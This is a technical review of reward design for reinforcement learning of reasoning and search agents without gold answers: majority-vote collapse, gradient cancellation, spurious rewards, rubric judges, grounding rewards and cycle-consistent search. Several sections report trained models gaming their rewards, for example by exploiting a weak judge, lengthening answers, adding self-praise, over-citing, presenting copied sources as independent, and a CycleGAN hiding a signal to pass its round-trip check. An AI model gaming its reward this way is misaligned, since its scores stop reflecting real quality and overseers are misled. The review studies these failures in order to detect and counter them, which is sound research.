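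In experiments by He and colleagues, training stayed stable on subsets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on subsets of 512 or more. They tested subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, training on each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with three random seeds gave the same result for the three smallest sizes. They propose that a model can memorise a few problems without changing much in general. After training on 32 problems, the model's outputs had moved only about half as far from the original model's as after training on 512.

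One further result is hard to explain by sharpening alone. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which a wrong answer received more than 40% of 64 votes. After 100 training steps, every label was wrong and the model was converging on those wrong answers, but it still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. In a smaller experiment, they trained on one problem at a time and rewarded mostly wrong answers, and the model's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. They reason that the model's confidence can agree with correctness on unseen problems even when it does not on the training problems. This describes the result but does not explain how rewarding a wrong answer to one problem improves the answer to another.

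Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a study of label-free training in which average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. use the timing of collapse to measure how suitable a model is for reinforcement learning. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards from the vote agree with the gold rewards. By then, nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers.

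Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on gold answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts with its chance of solving it in one. Finding the collapse step for all seven models took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them all on gold answers.

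Seven models are a small sample, and they fall into two clusters. With the settings chosen for speed, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. Much of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. If so, the measure separates good candidates from bad ones but is less useful for ranking the good ones.

He and colleagues also describe the measure as needing no gold answers, but their definition compares the vote's rewards with gold rewards. An organisation without any verified answers therefore could not compute it, though a modest set of checked questions might be enough.

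### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson and colleagues argue that the single question is the wrong unit of analysis. Each training step computes a gradient (the change in the model's parameters based on a question's rewards) for every question in the batch and applies the sum. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions.

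A wrong label therefore has little influence even on the question it applies to. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions from the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base on which the majority answer was wrong. They estimated that the summed update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions.

To compare the two kinds of training, they split the update from votes into two parts:

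G_vote = (1 − s)·G_gold + E

Here G_gold is the update that gold answers would have produced from the same rollouts. The shrinkage, s, is the fraction of G_gold missing from the update that votes produce. Shrinkage does little harm, because a shorter step in the right direction works like a lower learning rate. The misdirection, E, is perpendicular to G_gold and moves the model in a direction that gold answers would not. After 20 steps of training on votes, the shrinkage was 2%, the misdirection was 24% as long as G_gold, and the vote and gold updates were 14 degrees apart.

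Misdirection depends on whether the errors from different questions point the same way. Let R be the length of E divided by the length of G_gold, B the number of questions in the batch and ε the share of them with a wrong label. If the errors on single questions are about as large as the gold gradients, then

R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

where ρ_g is the average cosine between the gold gradients of two questions and ρₑ is the average cosine between the errors of two wrongly labelled ones. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

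Suppose that half the labels are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), R is 0.62 with 16 questions and 0.29 with 256. It keeps falling as the batch grows because the sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of the batch size, while the small part that the gold gradients share grows in proportion to the batch size. If the errors are as aligned as the gold gradients (ρₑ = 0.02), R is still 0.54 with 256 questions, and no batch size brings it below 0.5.

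The measured errors in the majority vote were nearly unrelated to one another. On questions where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong, the average cosine between the vote's errors was 0.0002, no higher than Wilson and colleagues found for a purely random reward. On questions where the majority answer was right, the average cosine between gold gradients was 0.022.

They also compared several rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They measured the cosine similarity between each reward's update and the gold update, and corrected it for sampling noise, because even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions. A corrected value of 1 means the reward pushes the model in the gold direction on average. Estimation error can raise the value slightly above 1.

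| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with the gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold answers, about 20% of rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold answers, about 20% flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold answers, about 30% flipped by a length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | graded reward | 0.902 |

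The length rule marks the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. It makes as many errors as the random flips in the row above, but they all favour short responses, so their effects add up. With about 30% of rewards flipped, the update points away from the gold direction.

Wilson and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen and Llama families. The corrected cosine for majority vote was within measurement error of 1 on all five, but the cosine for self-certainty varied much more. On Qwen2.5-7B it was only 0.536, mostly because self-certainty favoured responses of a certain length, and it rose to 0.959 after they removed the effect of length. On two Llama models it was still below 0.8 after this adjustment, which is consistent with the weak results Yang and colleagues got from confidence rewards on Llama models.

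Other research also suggests that the kind of error matters. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. In another, a faulty checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and the model finished at 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6%. But cancellation evidently does not protect every model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although by Wilson and colleagues' analysis this should only have made its training updates smaller.

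### Where training on votes falls behind

Most of the cosines above exclude questions on which the rollouts were all right or all wrong, because gold answers give no update there to compare against. Votes still give one whenever some rollouts disagree, even on questions that the model never answers correctly. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection in the batch rose from 43% to 75% of the length of the gold update. Training on hard questions therefore adds considerable movement that gold answers would not have caused.

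Votes and gold answers also gave different results in full training runs. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions in the same order, once with votes and once with gold answers. After 20 steps, training with votes had produced about 90% of the improvement in single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 that training with gold answers had. It produced only about a quarter of the improvement in majority-answer accuracy (Maj@64), which rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold answers.

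Training on votes in this run thus mostly made the model give its existing majority answer more often, as the sharpening account predicts. It also corrected some wrong majorities. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Training corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would, and made the majority answer wrong on three of the other 68. None of these problems was deliberately used for training, so the corrections had to come from training on other questions.

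Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap between votes and gold answers. The cause may be how errors accumulate over time. Wilson and colleagues compared nine consecutive steps and found an average cosine of 0.030 between the errors of different steps, against 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates. The errors therefore had a small common direction and accumulated slightly faster than a random walk. The runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single model, which is too little to show the long-term effect.

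The labels also have to be updated as the model trains. At step 20, votes from the untrained model were right on 33% of questions, compared with 35% for votes from the current model, but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. Voting only once, before training, would save compute but lose much of the benefit.

### Collapse that grows with the number of questions

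The stability of small training sets is a puzzle for any account that treats questions separately. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a simple model of N questions that have two possible answers each. The log-odds of the first answer to question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ is a parameter that affects only this question, v is a parameter shared by all questions, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. In a language model, v could stand for anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular format.

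At the start, the model favours the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half, so their effects on v cancel except for sampling noise. This noise tilts v slightly, say towards the first answer. The first answer then becomes slightly more common in every vote, which pushes v further in the same direction. With three rollouts per vote, this feedback operates when the model gives its preferred answers with a probability below about 79%, while questions on which it is more confident resist the tilt.

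The outcome depends on whether the questions become confident before the tilt grows large enough to flip them. Each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, whereas v gets a push from every question. A larger training set therefore slows down the individual questions without slowing down the tilt. Collapse sets in above a critical number of questions, roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial tilt and G is larger for models that start out less confident.

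In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for the preferred answers, the critical number of questions was about 536. With fewer questions, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. With clearly more, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question, so the vote reward was almost perfect but accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. The critical number is close to the threshold that He and colleagues observed, but this is a coincidence, because Ding was free to choose λ. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60.

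Ding also trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) to tell which half of a six-digit sequence has the larger sum. A version with no parameter that could shift all answers together never collapsed, but it did once such a parameter was added back. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse. However, forecasts based on the network's state before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always forecasting collapse, and one network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

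The two accounts from October 2026 agree that wrong labels do the most damage when they push many questions in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues find that having more questions in one update helps, while in Ding's account a larger training set hurts and the batch size matters little. These results seem to conflict, but they concern different quantities. The small common direction that Wilson and colleagues found in the errors could be an early form of the tilt in Ding's model, although their runs were too short to show whether it grows.

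The accounts differ over repetition. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate, so they recommend fresh and varied questions. In the experiments by He and colleagues, however, the run on 32 problems used each problem 600 times and stayed stable, while the run on 512 problems used each about 38 times and collapsed. Ding's account fits these results better. It suggests training in small portions or starting with questions the model is already confident about, but Ding has not tested these approaches.

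Researchers have proposed many ways to make votes more stable. TTRL-Guard, one of the methods listed in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), detects signs that the correct answer is vanishing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods without any outside signal can delay collapse, but a little outside checking did much more in the studies they review. In one study, gold answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, as long as the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random. In another, training that counted a vote only if a formal proof checker confirmed the winning answer did as well as training with gold answers.

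### Gains from random rewards

Much of the evidence for intrinsic rewards comes from Qwen models, which can improve on mathematics benchmarks with almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards and measured its improvement on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gold answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the untrained model | 27.1 |
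| Wrong answers only | 24.1 |
| A coin toss for each response | 21.4 |
| Any response with an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss thus recovered 74% of the gain from gold answers. Self-certainty recovered the same share on this benchmark in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who used a different Qwen model. A high share on a Qwen model therefore does not prove that a reward carries information about correctness.

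The effect was much weaker for other models and on newer problems. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data, even that model gained at most 4.5 points from any reward not based on gold answers. Training with gold answers had a clear advantage there.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of often reasoning in Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with each of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. In a later version of the paper, they attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far a single step can change a token's probability and tends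 to strengthen behaviour that was already common.

A rival explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated arithmetic problems, on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only with correct rewards. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) located layers in Qwen2.5 that retrieve memorised solutions after training on spurious rewards.

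The dispute is still open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting results, including experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. Gupta and Joshi add a third explanation, that strong models can improve under noisy rewards regardless of model family. All three explanations imply that a new reward should be compared with a random one, tried on a model outside the Qwen family, and tested on questions the model cannot have memorised.

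This problem affects the gradient measurements less, because votes gave a consistent push in the gold direction while a random reward did not, and the measurements included two Llama models. But Wilson and colleagues trained only a Qwen model, and He and colleagues used one in most of their experiments.

### From mathematics to facts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Wrong votes cancel when they come from slips peculiar to one problem, as they often do in mathematics. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to work less well in fields with widespread misconceptions.

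How much an error harms a search agent depends on whether it is shared across rollouts for one question or across many questions. If a page leads most rollouts to the wrong answer "Kentwood, Louisiana", it makes the label wrong for one question in a batch of perhaps several hundred. The batch-level account predicts little harm to the agent overall if the other wrong labels have unrelated causes.

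A source that misleads on many questions is more dangerous. If the training set included questions about the populations of hundreds of towns, and the document collection gave figures from an old census for all of them, the votes would reward the model each time for accepting the first figure it found and stopping its search. These errors would all push training in the same direction, so a larger batch would not average them out.

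Misconceptions probably lie somewhere in between. Two misconceptions about different subjects may have nothing in common except that the popular answer is wrong. But if the model learns from such votes to prefer whatever most web pages repeat, that preference carries over to other questions. The method of counting votes can also introduce a shared error. A vote over exact strings splits the support for long answers, so it favours short ones on every question, much like the length rule that reversed the gold update.

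Results on knowledge questions are inconclusive so far. Votes produced small and uneven changes on GPQA, which could reflect shared errors or missing knowledge. Wang and colleagues also tested methods on knowledge-intensive benchmarks, but they compared final accuracy, which does not show whether wrong votes on different questions push the model in the same direction.

A direct test would repeat the gradient measurement on a search dataset that has gold answers, such as HotpotQA. Researchers would sample several trajectories per question, compute one update from votes and another from gold answers on the same trajectories, and measure the average cosine between different questions' errors in the vote-based updates. If this cosine were as low as for a random reward, votes could guide a search agent's individual updates about as well as they do in mathematics. If it were close to the cosine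 between gold gradients, adding more questions per batch would not help, and training would need evidence from outside the agent's own answers.

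## Rewards from a judge model that reads the search and the answer

A judge model's input includes the search results, so it can use evidence from outside the agent's own answers. It scores the trajectory against a set of written criteria, often called a rubric.

An and colleagues built a judge of this kind as a baseline and call it the Constitutional Judge. It applies the same criteria to every question, along three dimensions:

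- Response quality is whether the answer meets the need behind the question, is factually accurate and has the right scope.
- Search progression is whether the queries develop coherently from one step to the next.
- Evidence synthesis is whether the answer accurately combines the information from the searches and leaves nothing important out.

Agents trained on this judge had higher average benchmark scores than agents trained on votes or confidence, for all three models An and colleagues tested.

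### From a score to an advantage

An and colleagues do not specify the judge's scale, so this example assumes it runs from 0 to 10. The table shows five possible rollouts for the question about where the singer of "Curious" was born, with the advantages GRPO would compute from the judge's scores and from exact match.

| Rollout | Judge's score | Advantage from the judge | Advantage from exact match |
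|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, from a page about the singer's birth | 9 | +1.01 | +0.82 |
| McComb, from the same page, after a redundant query | 8 | +0.62 | +0.82 |
| McComb, guessed after a search for the perfume only | 5 | −0.54 | +0.82 |
| Kentwood, from a page that wrongly gives it as her birthplace | 8 | +0.62 | −1.22 |
| Houston, with no evidence | 2 | −1.71 | −1.22 |

The judge discourages lucky guesses, which exact match rewards. But it also rewards the Kentwood rollout, in which the agent searched sensibly and accurately reported the contents of a bad page.

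### What a judge can check and what it has to know

A judge model can check some things by comparing parts of the trajectory, such as whether the cited passage supports the answer and whether a query builds on the previous result. But it has to rely on its own knowledge or on the sources to check whether the answer is true. The Constitutional Judge makes both kinds of check, since response quality includes factual accuracy.

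By comparing the question, the evidence and the agent's answer, a judge can catch some errors even when it doesn't know the right answer. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) documents that search agents sometimes find true evidence about a nearby question and use its answer for the original one. Telling the agents to check every constraint in the question made this mistake less common but did not eliminate it. For example, an agent asked where Britney Spears was born might answer Kentwood, based on a page that says only that she grew up there. A judge can catch this mistake because "grew up in" does not mean "was born in". But if the page falsely says that she was born in Kentwood, the judge will find no mismatch.

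Support is still the better basis for a reward, because the judge has all the text it needs to check it, and a person can review the decision by reading the same passage. A judge that relies on memory is in effect supplying its own gold answers, which are least likely to be correct in fields where gold answers are missing.

### Criteria written for each question

Many research agents now train on rubrics written separately for each question. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long reports with citations. A judge model scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the reward is mainly the weighted average of these scores.

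One experiment compared three ways of writing the judge's criteria. Training ran for 500 steps in each case, starting from a model that averaged 54.7 on four report-writing benchmarks. With one general set of criteria for all questions, the average rose only to 54.8. It reached 55.6 when a language model wrote criteria for each question from memory, and 56.7 when that model read search results first. The differences are small, but they suggest that a judge helps more when its criteria are based on retrieved evidence.

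In the full method, the criteria also change during training. At each step, a language model compares the rollouts for a question and proposes new criteria that capture their strengths and weaknesses. The software drops any criterion on which all the rollouts score the same, since it would add nothing to the GRPO advantages. Changing the criteria improved results by up to 2 points over keeping them fixed.

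Reinforcement learning raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6. Random rewards did worse than either fixed or changing criteria, so the improvement does not come only from the tendency of Qwen models to gain from almost any reward. The improvement also did not depend on a judge much stronger than the agent. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 when GPT-4.1 models wrote and applied the criteria, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model the agent was trained from, did so.

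Shao and colleagues did use gold answers before reinforcement learning. They trained the agent to imitate about 16,000 trajectories from GPT-5, after discarding those that answered a short question incorrectly.

Writing criteria for an existing question can miss things that the available documents would answer. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, therefore create the criteria before the question. A language model splits a topic into smaller and smaller questions, keeping those that retrieved documents can answer. It then turns the smallest ones into criteria and writes a research question that covers them. An agent trained on 8,864 such questions, using 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, performed about as well as DR Tulu. Zhu and colleagues estimate that DR Tulu's reinforcement learning took roughly 13 times as many GPU-hours.

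Criteria can also supplement gold answers. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) splits a multi-hop question into single facts. It rewards the agent for the share of these facts it establishes with cited evidence, as well as for a correct final answer.

### A reward for grounding across several sources

Even correct answers often rest on weak evidence. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 trajectories from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao whose answers had all passed an automatic check. In 33.2% of them, the agent cited several pages that all traced back to a single origin, such as news sites reprinting the same press release.

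Training on correct answers does not seem to solve these problems. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found no detectable improvement in how honestly agents cite after this training, though the comparison could not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model to judge how well an answer is grounded in the retrieved documents. The model applies up to six checks in order and stops at the first failure. The label y is the number of the failed check, or 7 if the answer passes them all, and the reward is (y − 1)/6.

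| First problem found | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim has no relevant citation | 1 | 0 |
| Only one cited source supports it | 2 | 0.17 |
| The cited sources share a single origin | 3 | 0.33 |
| The sources conflict, and the answer ignores this | 4 | 0.50 |
| The answer misstates what the sources agree on, or does not say which source supports which side | 5 | 0.67 |
| The answer weighs conflicting sources badly | 6 | 0.83 |
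| None | 7 | 1 |

None of the checks tests whether the answer is true. The last check requires some judgement about which sources are authoritative, but the judge's input includes each document's date and authority rating.

Calling a large model for every check on every rollout would be expensive, so Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to do the checks. Because ordinary trajectories rarely reach the later checks, the researchers created more examples by rewriting answers and, where necessary, adding documents to the search results. The trained model correctly labeled 83.9% of 1,160 test trajectories, compared with 38.3% before training.

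They then used it, with no reference answers, as the only reward for training a Qwen3-8B model. The search results were frozen, so the model received the question and the retrieved documents and wrote only the answer. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers the model gave to 512 questions before and after 200 training steps.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean label | 2.83 | 4.19 |
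| Answers with label 1 | 36.3% | 3.9% |
| Answers with label 3 | 24.0% | 33.6% |
| Answers with labels 5 to 7 | 19.1% | 40.2% |
| Answers with label 7 | 4.9% | 9.8% |

Much of the improvement came from the agent learning to cite at all. Among answers that passed the first check, the mean label rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. The better reward model still produced the better agent. With a less accurate version, which labelled 73.5% of the test trajectories correctly, the share of answers with labels 5 to 7 was about ten percentage points lower.

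A model could also raise its label by presenting copies of one report as independent confirmation. To detect this, Zhao and colleagues propose an "honest ceiling": if all the support in the retrieved documents has a single origin, a truthful answer can get at most label 3. A higher label must then mean that the judge made a mistake or that the model has learned to pass off copies as separate sources. They do not report separate results for questions with single-origin support, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is inflated.

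Gemini also applied the same six checks as the reward model. Using its scores guards against errors specific to the smaller model, but not against flaws in the checks. Because the search results were frozen, the experiment does not show whether the reward improves searching. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the reward makes answers more accurate.

A judge that compares an answer with its citations also cannot determine whether the agent used the evidence or already had the answer and found a citation afterwards. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) test this by deleting the retrieved passages and checking whether the answer changes. They train a small predictor on the agent's internal activations to estimate the result of this test, which avoids repeated deletions and judge calls during training. Their reward still uses gold answers to check correctness.

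### How training exploits a judge

Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that the judge overrates. The most detailed measurements of this effect come from models that answer medical and science questions without searching.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models grade the same answers. At regular intervals, they checked which criteria the weak judge had newly marked as met. The share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

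With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, this share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) found a related problem when judges could grade a criterion as "partially satisfied". They agreed less on that grade, both with each other and with human experts.

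#### Longer answers

Training with a judge that applies every criterion correctly can still make answers worse. The three stronger models preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they graded without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

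Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric rewards, but it also contains more false claims. The stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

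Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead tried leaving out a random share of each question's criteria at each training step. They use the same selection for all of a question's rollouts so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore doesn't earn a reward every time.

With the full rubric, Qwen3-8B's score from a stronger judge on research questions fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while its score from the training judge kept improving. Late in training, every answer to the science questions reached the length limit. Leaving out about half the criteria only slowed this exploitation of the reward. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, though its average over the last 200 steps was 7.0 points higher than with the full rubric.

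Stopping training early is another option, if there is a way to tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues sample answers from the model with the rubric in its prompt and measure how much less probable the same answers are without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. The training judge's score did not show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or nearly so.

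#### Self-praise and favoured wording

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to measure the harm from any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a judge one at a time. In one experiment, answers that contained self-praise earned a bonus of 0.5. Training with the ordinary judge raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

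The model being trained began exploiting some of the judge's biases much sooner than others. On a set of instruction-following tasks, exploitation began around step 116 when the judge favoured certain words, and around step 478 when it favoured self-praise. Early in training, good answers were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the favoured words but less likely to contain self-praise, so learning to give good answers also made the favoured words more common. Wang and colleagues also built an agent to look for the start of exploitation in training logs. This could help developers decide when to intervene, but it would not remove the bias.

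#### Citations that add nothing

Agents can exploit rewards for citations by taking shortcuts. An agent can cite every document it retrieved, which ensures that any necessary evidence it found is included. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) counters this by having the judge score how well the citations cover the reasoning and subtract a penalty for irrelevant ones. An agent can also copy passages word for word, which guarantees that its text matches the source. Shao and colleagues have the language model that writes the criteria look for such behaviour and add criteria that penalise it. They also split a training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, and the two performed similarly. If the other criteria already require well-supported claims, leaving out a separate citation reward may be the simplest way to avoid these shortcuts.

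## Rewarding searches from which the question can be reconstructed

Cycle-Consistent Search (CCS), which An and colleagues published in April 2026, also has another model read the search, but to reconstruct the question rather than to give a score. The model sees the search results and the agent's queries, with names replaced by tags. The closer its guess is to the real question, the higher the reward. The reasoning is that a search that gathered the right evidence shows what the agent was looking for, while one that stopped early or went off track points to a different question.

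### Translating there and back

The idea comes from translation. Someone who cannot read French can check a French translation by having another translator put it back into English and comparing the result with the original. Human translators have long used this check. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) calls the property being tested cycle consistency, meaning that if G maps x into another domain and F maps it back, F(G(x)) should be close to x. The paper's system, CycleGAN, used this constraint to learn to turn aerial photographs into maps without any matching pairs.

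*Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2016) used round-trip translation as a reward for reinforcement learning. One model translates a sentence, and another assigns a probability to the original sentence given the translation. The logarithm of that probability is the main reward, with a small bonus for translations that read naturally. Starting from models trained on 10% of 12 million sentence pairs, the method scored 27.50 on French to English in BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation. An ordinary model trained on all the pairs scored 27.49. With all the pairs, the new method reached 29.78, so the additional human translations still helped.

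A system can pass the round-trip test without translating well. Lample, Conneau and colleagues trained a translator with no sentence pairs, partly by having it reconstruct sentences (*Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, 2017). Such a model soon learns to copy its input word by word, so they dropped some words from the input and shuffled others. Without this noise, the English-to-French score on image captions fell from 27.48 to 16.76.

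Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN hid the information it needed to reconstruct an image. When it turned an aerial photograph into a map and back, the black dots on a white roof reappeared, although the map showed the roof as plain grey. CycleGAN had stored the dots in colour variations too faint to see, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. CycleGAN included a network that checked whether its maps looked real, but this check didn't prevent the hidden signal.

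A bad translation can also return the original sentence by accident. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives the example of "tit for tat", which the online translator Babelfish turned into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat" and then back into perfect English. Somers ran four texts through five free systems and found almost no correlation (−0.04 in BLEU) between the quality of the round trip and that of the outward translation. When a system fails to analyse a sentence, it translates word for word, which tends to bring the original words back. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) objects that BLEU was the wrong measure, since a later study with human ratings found a significant positive correlation.

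According to the review of this research in *INVAR-Agri* (2026), round-trip scores work well for comparing whole systems but poorly for single sentences. Lample and colleagues used the scores to decide when to stop training, and found a correlation of 0.95 with true translation quality. GRPO ranks single trajectories for the same question, which is the harder kind of comparison. Occasional misjudgements may cancel over a large batch, as wrong votes did in mathematics, but the errors won't cancel if the same trick works on every question.

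### From a search to a score

An and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. In a good trajectory, the agent searches for the architect and finds Adrian Smith, searches for Smith's birthplace and finds Chicago, then searches for Chicago's population and answers about 2.7 million.

The software first deletes the final answer, which often restates the question. Next, a small model that recognises names replaces those in the queries with tags, so that the reconstructor sees roughly this:

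- Who is the architect of the [LOC]?
- Where was [PERSON] born?
- What is the population of [LOC]?

The search engine received the full queries, and the search results remain unmasked. The reconstructor is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does not change during training. The first result names Smith as the architect of the Burj Khalifa, so Gemini can fill in the first tag. The other results link Smith to Chicago and give the city's population. Gemini can therefore infer that the user wanted the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born.

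An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, then converts the original question q and the reconstruction q̂ into lists of numbers, E(q) and E(q̂), which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The reward for the trajectory τ is their cosine similarity:

r(τ) = E(q) · E(q̂) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(q̂)‖)

It equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. GRPO compares this reward across five rollouts for the same question.

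In the table below, the complete, incomplete and misdirected searches come from An and colleagues. The other two rollouts and all the similarities are invented for illustration.

| Rollout | Reconstruction | Similarity | Advantage from CCS | Advantage from exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds Smith, Chicago and 2.7 million | The original question | 0.95 | +0.75 | +2.00 |
| Same searches, but misreports the number | The original question | 0.95 | +0.75 | −0.50 |
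| Stops at Chicago | Where was the architect born? | 0.80 | +0.22 | −0.50 |
| Follows the chief structural engineer to Fulton, Missouri | What is the population of the engineer's birthplace? | 0.80 | +0.22 | −0.50 |
| Finds nothing about the tower | None ("N/A") | 0.20 | −1.94 | −0.50 |

The complete searches rank highest, as intended. But the failed reconstruction lowers the average so much that the incomplete and misdirected searches also get positive advantages. If the last rollout had scored 0.80 instead, their advantages would have been −0.82. One very low reward in a group can thus make training mostly discourage that rollout and do little to separate mediocre searches from good ones.

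### What the objective measures

An and colleagues derive the reward from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the question Q and the trajectory 𝒯 it is

I(Q; 𝒯) = H(Q) − H(Q | 𝒯)

where H(Q) is the uncertainty about the question beforehand and H(Q | 𝒯) is what remains after reading the trajectory. If the question is one of eight equally likely ones, H(Q) is 3 bits. A trajectory that narrows them to two equally likely candidates leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 bits.

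The agent doesn't influence which questions it gets, so H(Q) is fixed. Maximising mutual information therefore means maximising the average of log P(q | τ), which makes the question as predictable as possible from the trajectory. Nobody can compute the true probability, so An and colleagues use the reconstructor's estimate instead.

In practice, they depart further from the derivation by rewarding the similarity between the question and one sampled reconstruction, whereas Xia and colleagues rewarded the log-probability itself. Similarity tolerates changes in wording, but which differences affect the reward now depends on the embedding model. Two long questions that differ only in "architect" and "structural engineer" may have very similar embeddings, even though those words lead to different people.

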